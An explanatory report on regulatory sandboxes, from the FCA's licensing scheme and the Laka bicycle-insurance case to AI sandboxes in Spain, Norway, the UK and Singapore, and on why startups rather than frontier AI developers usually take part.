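# Why startups rather than frontier AI developers enter regulatory sandboxes

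## What a regulatory sandbox gives a company and what it asks in return

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a company's test of a new product for a limited time. The company gets guidance on the rules and sometimes relief from them. In exchange, it keeps the test small, protects the customers who take part and reports what happened.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Most financial services there require a licence, so a newcomer had to pay for an application before it could find out whether anyone wanted its product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report to the Treasury, proposed a "safe space" for testing such products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". By the FCA's count, more than 95 other regulators have since copied the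 scheme. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, by the law professor Allen, traces the model from finance to self-driving vehicles, legal practice and now AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, as Marcelin explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing.

Most companies that enter sandboxes are small and young, and the developers of the most capable AI models are largely absent. The reason for their absence matters beyond industrial policy, because if those developers have little reason to apply, a regulator may be unable to use sandboxes to oversee them. Allen also lists unrepresentative participation as one limit on what regulators can learn from trials.

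### From application to exit

Laka, a startup that insures bicycles, went through the FCA scheme. It charges customers nothing in advance. At the end of each month, it adds up the claims from a group of cyclists, divides the cost among them and adds a 25% fee, capping each bill at around the market rate. Laka (2017) recalled having "not a single line of code" when it joined a startup programme about a year before its launch.

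Laka did not know which licence to seek, because a business that settles claims first and collects from customers afterwards looks partly like an insurer's agent and partly like a lender. A wrong application would have wasted its time and money.

To enter the sandbox, a company has to meet all five of the conditions in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*:

- In scope: the activity falls within the FCA's remit and the product is meant for the UK market.
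- Genuine innovation: few comparable products exist.
- Consumer benefit: customers are likely to get a better deal, and the company has thought about the risks to them.
- Readiness: the company has a developed test plan, the money and partners to carry it out, and adequate safeguards.
- Need for support: the company needs a live test and cannot easily get its answer in another way.

Company size matters when the FCA assesses whether an applicant needs support. An applicant has a stronger case if it has no other way to engage with the FCA, or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short test. A dedicated FCA supervisor or a large compliance department weakens the case. These are only indicators, and none disqualifies an applicant. The FCA invites companies of all sizes on the scheme's main web page, *Regulatory Sandbox*, and several large banks have entered. But an established company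 has to explain why contacting its supervisor would not be enough.

The FCA admitted companies in batches when Laka entered, but since 2021 it has taken applications all year round. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first check takes two to three weeks, and a review by a panel of senior decision-makers takes another eight to twelve. Companies that fail the first check get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. Those that pass both stages have about four weeks to prepare with a case officer, who remains their main contact. Together they settle what the test will measure, its size, what the company will report and how it will protect customers. The test normally lasts around six months, so it ends about nine or ten months after the application, not counting the time it takes to get a licence.

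The FCA first gave Laka an informal steer, a non-binding view on how the rules might apply to an early idea. This helped Laka identify which regulated activities it would carry out. Laka then applied for a restricted authorisation, a licence limited to the small scale of a sandbox test, and worked out a test plan with the regulator. It also partnered with Zurich, an established insurer. Evans (2018), in *Zurich backs FCA sandbox tested insurtech Laka*, reported that Zurich was backing the startup financially as well.

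The live test began in January 2018. No customer made a claim before the end of March, so Laka charged nothing until it sent out the first small bills in April. It put the average saving against the market price at around £47, for a customer with a £2,187 bicycle. With so few claims in four months, the test could not show how the model would cope with many thefts at once, when the cap on bills would start to matter. It did give Laka a working product with paying customers, and a longer partnership with Zurich followed.

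After a test, a company has three months to send the FCA a final report. If it holds a restricted authorisation and wants to launch, it applies to have the restrictions lifted. Laka did so and now trades under a full licence.

Admission to a sandbox does not guarantee that a company can run a test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), nine of the first fifty participants could not run one, in some cases because they could not secure the partners they needed. Banks also refused accounts to some participants, especially payment companies and those using blockchain-type ledgers, despite their place in the sandbox.

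### The four tools

When the FCA designed the scheme, it found that companies without a licence worried about the cost of getting one. Restricted authorisation reduces that cost by fitting the licensing requirements to the scale of the test. In return, the company must keep to the volumes in its test plan. The FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool in the first year, and the vast majority of startups needed it.

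Some sandbox participants wanted to underwrite insurance themselves but could not meet the entry requirements for an insurer, even for a small trial. They could instead act as intermediaries while an established insurer carried the risk, as Laka did with Zurich.

Companies that already held a licence, and technology suppliers working with them, worried more that the FCA would object to the new product later. The remaining tools address that risk. In individual guidance, the FCA explains how it interprets its rules for a particular test, and it will not act against a company that follows the guidance. A waiver removes or modifies a particular rule for the test. The FCA described waivers as the only option where a test might break a rule. The law allows them only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver does not harm the FCA's objectives.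 Where neither is possible, the FCA can issue a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test.

The FCA can grant relief only within its own powers, and it cannot waive national or international law. A no-enforcement letter covers only disciplinary action by the FCA, and only during the test, so the company stays liable to its customers. The FCA also warns applicants that its help does not replace a compliance consultant. It will answer questions about the rules, but the company must work out how to comply and show that it does.

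### What the company accepts

Every company in the FCA's first two batches had to write an exit plan so that the company could stop its test at any point with little harm to customers. One company used its plan after too few customers signed up. The FCA fitted other safeguards to the product. A property company promised customers an interest-free loan if it failed to sell their home within 90 days, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case many sales fell through. Companies that sent money abroad using digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the funds went missing. In most tests of automated financial advice, qualified advisers checked the algorithm's output.

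A participant also lets the regulator watch its business closely, which regulators value highly. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Update on the functioning of innovation facilitators* (2023) collected answers from the authorities that run 12 of the 14 financial sandboxes in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Their leading objective was to learn about financial innovations and the risks these pose. Few aimed to make market entry cheaper or faster, although that was the first benefit the FCA had listed in 2015. A company that applies in order to reach the market faster may therefore be dealing with a regulator that runs its sandbox mainly to learn.

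### Other schemes called sandboxes

Allen describes the basic premise of a sandbox as fewer rules and less risk of enforcement, which fits some schemes far better than others. One country in the European survey exempts sandbox tests by law from the usual financial legislation, although the company must still obey data protection and money-laundering rules and must not endanger customers. Another authority told the European Supervisory Authorities that it grants no waivers and therefore needed no special legal mandate to open its scheme. Individual guidance is the most common tool in the surveyed sandboxes, and none of them can waive EU law requirements. The FCA's scheme lies between these two examples, since the regulator can relax some rules but often only advises on them.

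The word "sandbox" also covers technical test environments, which offer data, software or computing power but don't necessarily tell a company whether its product is legal. In 2015 the FCA suggested that the industry build a "virtual sandbox" where companies could try products on shared data without touching the real market. It expected small startups to benefit most, because a number of large firms already had such facilities. The FCA now runs a similar Digital Sandbox. It has added a Supercharged Sandbox for AI, which, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*, provides enhanced data sets, AI software and computing on Nvidia hardware.

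*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical from regulatory AI sandboxes by whether an authority is involved. In a technical sandbox, a developer measures properties such as accuracy, bias and robustness outside any formal legal process. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority helps the developer interpret the law and apply it to the product. The two can be combined. A company might bring existing test results to the regulator and ask only for legal guidance, or it might run the tests while in the regulatory sandbox, in which case the regulator needs technical experts available.

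An innovation hub offers less than any of these. Companies can ask a regulator questions and receive non-binding guidance, but there is no trial. In October 2023 all 30 EEA countries had at least one hub for finance, but only 12 had a sandbox. Many companies go to a hub first, and its staff may help them prepare a sandbox application. The FCA's equivalent is Innovation Pathways. When Green Growth, which makes an app for environmentally friendly investments, applied to the sandbox, the FCA supported it through Innovation Pathways instead. One European country has given up its sandbox and kept only its hub because the word "sandbox" had misled companies about what they would get.

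### Models, systems and their makers

The AI Act defines a sandbox, in a passage Marcelin quotes, as a framework for "providers or prospective providers of AI systems". The Act regulates AI systems separately from general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a product or service that uses AI. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

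A company that sells recruitment software might pay for access to a large language model, write instructions for judging job applications, connect the model to a database of candidates and add a screen that shows recruiters a ranking. The finished software is an AI system. The language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model, which another customer may be using to draft contracts or answer complaints. A sandbox trial of the recruitment software could show whether the ranking treats applicants fairly, but it would reveal little about what the model can do when used for other purposes. The company that trained the model might have no part in the trial, although it also provides an AI system if it sells its own chatbot.

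A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. A startup is a young company still building its first products. "Small or medium-sized enterprise" (SME) is a legal category, which the EU defines as a business with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A firm that has sold accounting software for thirty years can be an SME without being a startup.

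A company can also be both a startup and a frontier developer. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was training large language models well before it released its first commercial product in 2023. A frontier developer in its early years could even fall within the SME limits, which don't depend on what a company's models can do. Because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a laboratory with a hundred staff, no sales and billions in the bank could qualify, unless larger companies owned so much of it that their figures were added to its own.

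## Who has entered financial sandboxes

The FCA has the longest record of who uses a regulatory sandbox. In its first two cohorts, 146 companies applied and the FCA accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those had tested a product or were still testing it. When the FCA reviewed the first year, it found that the sandbox had been most popular with startups and companies that did not yet hold an FCA licence.

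A few large companies took part from early on. In 2018, the FCA accepted 29 of 69 applicants to its fourth cohort. Five of the 29, about a sixth, were large firms, including the bank NatWest, according to Finextra's *FCA welcomes firms working on crypto-assets to latest sandbox cohort*. Markets Media reported from the FCA's announcement that this was more large firms than in any earlier cohort.

### Recent applicants

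The FCA's later figures on company size describe applicants, most of whom it turns down, and combine the sandbox with the FCA's advice service. Between 2014 and 2021, 84% of the companies that applied for support were startups that had not begun trading, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA fintech applications top 2,000 since 2014*. For 2025, the FCA's *Innovation Insights* counts 194 applications to the sandbox and Innovation Pathways together. Startups with fewer than ten employees made up 87% of the applicants, and 90% were using the FCA's innovation services for the first time. The two startup percentages don't show a trend, because the first is based on whether companies had begun trading and the second on how many staff they had.

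The 87% also doesn't show which companies got in. The FCA accepted 22% of the 194 applications, or about 43. Roughly 25 of the applicants were not tiny startups, so larger or older companies could in theory have taken more than half of the places. The sandbox alone received about 95 of the applications and accepted 13% of them, or about a dozen companies.

Probably few of that dozen were large. The FCA profiles three companies it has admitted to the sandbox, all run by their founders. Bourn AI uses generative AI and bank data to help assess small businesses for loans against their unpaid invoices. Count Finance has an app that gives fully automated financial advice. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial and legal documents clearer for customers, has won a place twice. But the FCA chose these companies as success stories, and three examples cannot replace a breakdown of participants by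 size.

The number of applications and acceptances is much better documented. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, covers the scheme from its opening to March 2026:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
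| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some of these numbers are rough, because the FCA worked out a few from published totals and some applications may still have been awaiting a decision when it counted them. It also lists 55 acceptances for the first two cohorts, against 50 in its 2017 review, without explaining the difference. Even so, places have clearly become harder to get. The FCA accepted a third of applicants across the seven cohorts, but only a tenth in the latest year. Applications nearly tripled that year, while the number of companies accepted fell by two.

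The sandbox was always the smaller part of the FCA's support for new products. By the end of 2022 the FCA had supported 867 companies, according to its *Innovation Hub* (2023), but had accepted only 168 companies and products for sandbox testing. Most of the rest used Innovation Pathways.

New regulation also affects who applies. Payments and digital assets accounted for 35% of the 2025 applications to the two services, more than any other sector. Most of these applicants wanted to clarify their regulatory position before September 2026, when crypto companies were due to start applying for licences under new rules. Companies applying for their first licence have more questions for a regulator than those that have held one for decades.

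### How the FCA chooses

The FCA's "need for support" criterion is the most likely to work against a large company. Suppose a bank and a startup both want to test an app that moves customers' spare cash into savings. The bank already has a licence, employs lawyers who know the rules and can ask its supervisor questions, so it could probably offer the app to a few hundred customers without any special arrangement. The startup may need a licence before it can offer the app to anyone, and it may not know which one.

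Those advantages weaken the bank's application, but the bank could be admitted if it needed one of the sandbox tools or if its product did not fit the existing rules.

This preference was already in an earlier version of the rules, the FCA's *Sandbox eligibility criteria*, which counted it against a company if a dedicated supervisor could answer its question or if the company could easily run the test without the FCA. The FCA has since added "significant regulatory compliance resource" to the list of negative signs. Its *Innovation Pathways eligibility criteria* contain a similar condition for the advice service, which is meant for questions that a company's existing supervisor can't answer.

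Companies often bring very basic questions to the FCA. Payment companies ask which kind of licensed business they are. Companies with investment apps ask when general guidance becomes regulated advice. moneyGPS, an Australian company with a financial guidance product, used Innovation Pathways to find out whether it needed permission to operate in the UK. An established bank would normally have staff who could answer such questions.

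According to the FCA, 59% of the applications it declined in 2025/26 failed the need-for-support test and 58% failed the genuine innovation test. An application can fail on several grounds, and at least 17% of those declined failed both tests. The FCA suggests that some products have become ordinary and that new rules and guidance have answered some of the questions companies used to ask.

In 2025, about 150 of the 194 applications to the two services were unsuccessful, and most of these came from tiny startups rather than banks. Only about 25 of the 194 applications came from other applicants, so tiny startups must have submitted at least 125 or so of the unsuccessful ones. A startup fails the need-for-support test if its product fits comfortably within existing rules, since it can then apply for a licence in the ordinary way. The FCA also says that it often rejects budgeting tools that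 resemble existing ones, buy-now-pay-later schemes and payment services that are no longer new, all of which startups commonly offer.

The applicants were overwhelmingly small companies even before the FCA had rejected anyone. The FCA's criteria can still affect who applies, because companies read them first. One bank may well decide not to apply after seeing how the criteria treat companies like it, while another may never have been interested. Neither appears in the application figures, so they cannot separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of companies' own choices.

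The scheme suits newcomers for two other reasons. The FCA gives priority to companies that can move quickly towards a licence, including by applying for one within three months, and a bank that already holds the licence it needs has no reason to apply. More mature companies also have an alternative in the Scale-up Unit, which the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the supervisor of banks and insurers) have set up for licensed companies that are growing fast. The unit's first group had six members.

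The FCA plans to draw in more established companies in 2026–27, particularly in general insurance and in wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with one another. It wants them to use its testing routes when they modernise market infrastructure or develop products based on data. The plan suggests that these companies are not already applying in large numbers.

### Other countries' rules on who may enter

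A 2019 survey shows that regulators elsewhere do not generally shut large companies out, so a formal ban is not the usual reason where large companies are scarce. For the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey*, the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, approached 62 financial regulators and received 31 responses, covering 28 countries. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* reports that as many respondents admitted licensed incumbents as admitted new fintech companies.

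The survey is less helpful on who took part. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* adds public information on nearly 100 companies in 12 sandboxes. About 30% of the projects involved payments, and nearly as many involved exchanges, settlement and other services for financial institutions. The paper sorts the companies by sector, not size, so its data cannot confirm that the British pattern holds elsewhere. It also found that most sandboxes were small. The average sandbox in the survey had 13 applications, while the average innovation hub had accepted 170. In a scheme that small, adding or removing two or three banks would change the percentages a great deal.

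### South Korea, where incumbents dominate

South Korea's financial sandbox began with a majority of newcomers and now consists mostly of established companies. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) has run it since April 2019. The FSC designates individual services, and each designation exempts the company from licensing and other rules for up to four years. Of the first 102 designations, up to May 2020, 54 went to fintech companies, 39 to financial institutions, and nine to technology companies and public bodies.

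The fintech share of Korean sandbox approvals fell from 56% in 2019 to 7% in 2025, Lee reported for the news site DigitalToday. By the end of 2025, financial companies held 76% of all approvals to date and fintech companies 14%. The Korean scheme is also far larger than the British one, in which the FCA had accepted about 200 applications in ten years. By April 2026 the Korean regulator had designated 1,059 services, of which 436 had reached the market, according to the journalist 임 (2026) in *핀테크 우수 사업자에 인허가 패스트트랙 적용*.

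The Korean percentages count services, so a bank with ten designations is counted ten times. A count of companies might show a smaller gap. The counting method would not explain the reversal, because the regulator already counted services in 2020, when fintech companies were ahead.

Part of the explanation is a security rule called network separation, which requires financial companies to keep their internal systems apart from outside networks. This makes it difficult for a bank to use a generative AI model that runs on another company's servers. In August 2024, the FSC (2024) announced that financial companies would be able to use generative AI, and more kinds of cloud software, through sandbox exemptions.

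Large companies took up the offer at once. The first ten generative AI services came from nine financial companies, including the banks Shinhan and KB and the insurers Kyobo Life and Hanwha Life, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Designates First Innovative Service Based on Generative AI*. By April 2026 the regulator had designated 169 such services and companies had launched 45 of them, Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (2026).

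However well a Korean bank's lawyers understand network separation, the bank still needs an exemption, which the regulator grants through the sandbox. A British bank with a question about the rules can often get an answer from its supervisor. That difference is consistent with the contrast between the two schemes, but generative AI cannot explain all of that contrast. The 169 generative AI services were only about 16% of all Korean designations, and the fintech share also depended on how many startups applied and how the regulator judged them.

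The Korean regulator's admission standards seem to have made it harder for startups to enter. It assessed them against fixed requirements such as financial soundness, which a young company with little capital may struggle to meet. Under the British criteria, by contrast, having compliance resources can count against an applicant. The list of participants in both countries therefore partly reflects the regulator's admission criteria.

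Korea's regulator, the FSC, now treats the dominance of financial companies as a problem. In June 2026 it promised startups more opportunities to apply and more help after their trials (FSC, 2026). It plans to put less weight on startups' finances and more on their prospects, such as whether they could attract investors. It also wants to raise the maximum grant for test costs from 120 million to 200 million won and to cover the full cost of liability insurance, instead of at most half. Some startups would get the exclusive right to run their service from the day of designation, so that a larger company could not copy the idea. At present that protection begins only after the sandbox period, once the company has a full licence.

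Established companies enter sandboxes less often when they have less to gain. Korean securities firms received 13 sandbox designations between January and September 2026, 80% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to 노 (2026), in *증권가 혁신 실험 뜸해졌다···샌드박스 지정 1년 새 80% 급감*. Delays to new laws on digital assets and tokenised securities had given the firms less reason to develop and propose new services. Many had turned to making money from their services already in the sandbox, and doubts were growing about whether a successful trial would lead to permanent approval.

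## Who has entered AI sandboxes

AI sandboxes have admitted a more varied group than the FCA's financial sandbox. Their participants include young software companies, hospitals, banks, a police college and an aircraft manufacturer. Most use AI for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or predicting heart failure. Companies that train general-purpose models are rare, although several have taken part in Singapore.

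| Scheme | Applications | Participants | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's data protection sandbox, 2021–23 | 63 | 13 | Technology companies and public bodies |
| Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, 2023 | no figure | 16 | Model developers, cloud companies, auditors, testers and a bank |
| Singapore's AI assurance pilot, to May 2025 | no figure | 17 | Companies using generative AI, paired with 16 specialist testers |
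| Spain's AI Act pilot, 2025–26 | 44 | 12 | Technology companies, a research foundation and Airbus |
| FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, first group, 2025–26 | 132 | 22 | Technology companies, two banks and a building society |
| FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, second group, 2026 | 199 | 21 | Technology companies, a pensions provider and a debt charity |

The participant numbers are not strictly comparable, because Spain counts AI systems, Norway counts projects and the others count organisations.

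### Spain's twelve high-risk systems

In August 2025, Spain was the only EU country with an AI Act sandbox in operation, according to Marcelin. Its pilot took only high-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to strict requirements because of what people use them for. Participants therefore had much the same question about what those requirements would mean for their products. The programme began with training on the rules. Participants then analysed and adapted their systems before a final compliance check.

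The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, Spain's digital ministry, named all twelve providers in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). Dedomena entered software that uses people's bank transactions to estimate whether they will repay a loan. Veridas entered an age check for tobacco vending machines, and Herta Security entered a facial recognition system for picking people out of crowds. Adevinta Jobs, which runs the job site InfoJobs, entered a tool that ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a vacancy. Shakers matches freelancers with companies' projects. Imotion Analytics monitors transport infrastructure, and Loradix protects the data that electricity networks exchange with remote meters.

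Three of the companies work in health. Bit&Brain treats sleep problems using data from devices that patients wear at home, Tucuvi has a voice assistant that calls patients to check on them, and Made of Genes estimates the risk of diseases such as diabetes. A Galician research foundation entered a system for processing transcripts of emergency calls. Airbus entered an assistant that answers questions about operating instructions.

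The ministry did not give the size of each provider. Airbus and Adevinta are large international groups, and the other companies look like specialists with a narrow range of products. In April 2025 the ministry said it expected 18 SMEs and six startups at the first meeting, but in June 2026 *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) gave the same totals as the source of the 44 applications. The totals add up to twice the number of places, so they cannot describe the participants.

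Eleven of the twelve systems completed the programme. It also produced compliance guidelines for other companies, which AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, published that December.

### Norway's mix of companies and public bodies

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, set up an AI sandbox in 2020 and began work with its first four projects the following spring. It commissioned an outside evaluation, *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), which reports 63 applications over four rounds, 41 from the private sector and 22 from the public sector. Datatilsynet admitted 13 projects, about one in five.

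Datatilsynet's sandbox mainly offers advice. The regulator cannot waive data protection law and provides no test platform, but it does not intend to take corrective action against participants while they are in the scheme. A team of lawyers, technologists and social scientists holds three to five workshops with each participant over three to six months, then writes a public report. The scheme can take only a few projects at a time.

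The evaluation describes twelve of the projects. Companies led six of them, and public bodies or publicly owned companies led the other six. At least three of the companies were startups:

- Secure Practice, which Tech Brew (2021) described as an information security startup, wanted to profile employees by the security risk they posed, so that their employers could give them suitable training.
- Finterai wanted to help banks detect money laundering by training a shared model without pooling their customers' transactions.
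- Mobai was developing a form of facial recognition that would protect people's privacy.

The public bodies had similar problems. NAV, the national welfare agency, asked whether it could lawfully predict which people on sick leave would still need help two months later. Ahus, a hospital, asked whether an algorithm for predicting heart failure might work less well for some groups of patients. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, asked how to explain the use of AI in its app.

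These questions arise whenever an organisation applies AI to personal records, and a national agency with its own lawyers may be as unsure of the answers as a company with five staff. This helps explain why Norway's sandbox has appealed to large organisations. They also take part because Datatilsynet deliberately looks for a range of participants, from small startups to large public bodies.

Datatilsynet received 25 applications in the first round of its sandbox, 21 in the second, 11 in the third and six in the fourth. It attributed the decline to less advertising and, in the third round, to a clearer description of the projects it wanted. Many early applicants had mainly asked whether they had a legal basis for using personal data, which was not what the authority most wanted to explore. Stenstadvold and colleagues thought some of these applicants had misunderstood what a sandbox was.

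The scheme became permanent in 2023 and now also takes projects that do not involve AI. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists recent participants including Stø, the company behind Norway's BankID electronic identity, and the banking group Eika. Both wanted to know how far companies may share customer data.

Datatilsynet took much of its method from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's sandbox is also free and open to organisations of all sizes. A company with a single new question may not need it, because the ICO has a separate advice service that replies within 15 working days, according to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Learning from Practice* (2025).

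### The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox

Participants in the Supercharged Sandbox, the FCA's technical test environment for AI, work with mentors and synthetic data, which imitates real financial records. They build and test early versions of a product and present the results at a showcase. Taking part does not mean the FCA has approved the product.

The first group ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The FCA received 132 applications and accepted 22 companies (17%). Companies whose software helps others follow regulations submitted 38% of the applications. For the second group, which started in July 2026, the FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*. The acceptance rate therefore fell to about 11%.

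Most participants are little known, but some are established companies. The FCA's *AI Lab* lists 23 names for the first group, one more than the official total. They include the banks Virgin Money and Shawbrook and the building society Principality. The second group includes the pensions provider Scottish Widows, the payments company TrueLayer and a debt charity, the Money Advice Trust. Participants are working on fraud detection, payments by AI agents, support for vulnerable customers and compliance software. The FCA has not published the participants' sizes.

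### Singapore, where frontier developers took part

At least two frontier developers, Anthropic and Google, have joined an AI sandbox. Both appear in the *List of Participants in Sandbox* for the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in 2023. The list also includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, which train general-purpose models too, though it is debatable which of them were near the frontier at the time. OpenAI and Meta are not on the list. The other participants include the bank OCBC, the telecoms company Singtel, the accounting firms Deloitte and EY, and small companies such as Resaro.AI.

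Singapore's generative AI evaluation sandbox was designed to include model developers. IMDA wanted each project, where possible, to bring together a company that had trained a model, a company that had built a product on it and an independent tester, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches generative AI evaluation sandbox*. The sandbox aimed to develop better ways of evaluating generative AI outside the companies that make it. In return, developers would learn what outside testers looked for.

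This may not count as a regulatory sandbox. Regulators were involved, including the Personal Data Protection Commission, but the purpose was to develop tests rather than to help one company bring a product to market legally. The participant list does not show what each company contributed. Anthropic and Google may have put models through new tests, or only provided access and advice.

Google later took part in a second Singaporean scheme, as a partner rather than an applicant. In August 2025 it set up an AI Agents Sandbox with IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech, the government's technology agency, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners*. The four partners tested AI agents and then published a joint paper on deploying them safely, TechNode Global reported.

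Singapore's main AI sandbox now excludes model developers. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation run the Global AI Assurance Sandbox for companies that build or use generative AI applications. It covers the applications, "not the underlying foundation models" (roughly the same as general-purpose AI models). By May 2025, the pilot had paired 17 such companies with 16 specialist testers, according to the OECD. The scheme became permanent that July.

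Participants bring products that are already live or close to it. In one pairing that the AI Verify Foundation describes, impress.ai worked with the tester Asenion on the risks of a recruitment application. In others, the supermarket operator FairPrice Group had its tester examine a public chatbot, and the property company CDL looked at how its AI agents behaved. The main question is what to test and how, so a large retailer can benefit as much as a startup.

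### Frontier models without their developers

No frontier developer is among the named participants in Spain's pilot, Norway's sandbox, the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox or the FCA's separate AI Live Testing scheme (FCA, 2026). The lists are slightly incomplete, because the FCA has named only 19 of the 21 organisations in the second Supercharged group and the Norwegian evaluation describes only 12 of the 13 projects. This finding does not cover the sandboxes run by the British and French data protection authorities, or the agreements that the US state of Utah makes with AI companies.

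Frontier models have entered these sandboxes more often than their developers have. For example, Airbus, not Google, took part in the Spanish pilot with an assistant that uses Google's Gemini to answer questions about a chosen document.

In Norway, the technical university NTNU worked with Datatilsynet (2024) in a regulatory sandbox to find out what would happen to personal data if it switched on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which relied on OpenAI's models. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI was the participant, and the questions concerned NTNU's duties as the organisation using the software.

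In the FCA's scheme, Anthropic gives the second Supercharged group access to its Claude models and its coding tool, Claude Code, to speed up development. The FCA describes this as support for the participants and does not list Anthropic among the accepted companies. Nvidia similarly supplies computing and software. One participant, Ubyx, is "partnering with Amazon", which trains models and hosts those of other companies, but Ubyx holds the place in the scheme.

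As a supplier, a frontier developer can win customers and see how companies use its model without submitting its own product to the regulator.

### What the participant counts can show

Most companies are small, so a list full of small companies does not prove that sandboxes especially attract them. According to the government's yearly estimates, around 95% of UK businesses have fewer than ten employees. That figure includes many self-employed people with no staff, and among businesses with at least one employee, the share is roughly four-fifths. The FCA says tiny startups made up 87% of its 2025 applicants, which is between those two figures, although it describes a narrower group.

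The same comparison makes large companies look overrepresented. Businesses with 250 or more employees make up about 0.1% of UK businesses, but three of the 23 participants in the first Supercharged group (13%) were banks or building societies of that size.

Neither comparison is fair, because the total includes hairdressers and plumbers, who have no reason to test a financial product with the FCA. A better baseline would be companies that are developing a new financial product and are unsure how to test it or which rules apply. That group would have a smaller share of one-person businesses and a larger share of banks.

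There are so few frontier developers that sandboxes could easily include none by chance. If 5,000 AI companies were eligible, six of them frontier developers, and regulators filled 100 places by lottery, each company would have a 2% chance of a place. The expected number of frontier developers admitted would be 6 × 0.02, or 0.12, and the chance that none got in would be about 0.98⁶, or 89%.

An unbiased lottery would usually leave out all six frontier developers. Even if each were ten times as likely to get in as any other company, all six would still miss out about a quarter of the time. Regulators would have to fill almost 2,000 of the 5,000 places before the chance of missing all six fell below 5%. Spain's pilot, Norway's first four rounds and the two Supercharged groups had only 68 places in total.

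The presence of frontier developers in a sandbox is much more informative than their absence. Anthropic and Google both joined Singapore's 2023 scheme, which had 16 participants. In the same hypothetical lottery, the chance that two or more of the six developers would get places in a sandbox of that size is about one in 7,000. A better explanation than chance is that IMDA had designed the scheme around model developers.

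Such companies have little to apply for under the other schemes' rules. When Spain first invited expressions of interest, it planned to select general-purpose systems and foundation models alongside high-risk systems, according to the law firm ECIJA. Its later call for applications covered only high-risk AI systems (ECIJA, 2024). Singapore's assurance sandbox excludes foundation models. Norway accepts only organisations that Datatilsynet supervises, and a foreign developer with its European base in another country would normally answer mainly to the regulator there. The FCA wants products for financial services and asks whether the applicant clearly needs the computing and data on offer. A company that owns or rents vast computing clusters would struggle to show that it needs more computing.

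These rules do not entirely exclude frontier developers. One that built a recruitment tool, for example, could have applied to the Spanish pilot with it. Participant lists leave out rejected applicants, so a developer's absence from them does not mean it never applied.

Entry is voluntary, so who enters depends on incentives as well as rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies companies that intend to sell high-risk systems as the obvious audience for the EU's sandboxes. Those companies must show that their product meets the Act's requirements before they can put it on the market, and a sandbox can help them prepare. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model does not face this pre-market assessment.

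## What a small firm gains

A place in a sandbox can help a startup get its licence, and may also bring advice, customers and some credibility with investors. The FCA has published encouraging figures on these benefits, but few of them compare participants with similar companies that stayed out. Two groups of economists have tried to make that comparison, and they disagree about whether participation itself helps.

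### A way into a licensed market

To get an ordinary licence, a company must show that it has the skills and money to run a business it has not yet started. With a restricted authorisation, a startup can begin on a small scale. When it later applies to have the restrictions lifted, it can point to real customers and a record of how it treated them. The FCA reported in 2017 that most companies that received a restricted authorisation in the first year went on to get a full one.

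Three-quarters of the companies in the first cohort completed their tests, and around 90% of those were continuing towards a wider launch. The FCA later counted 24 companies in that cohort, which implies that 18 finished and about 16, two-thirds of those admitted, were preparing to launch. Some of them may never have reached the market.

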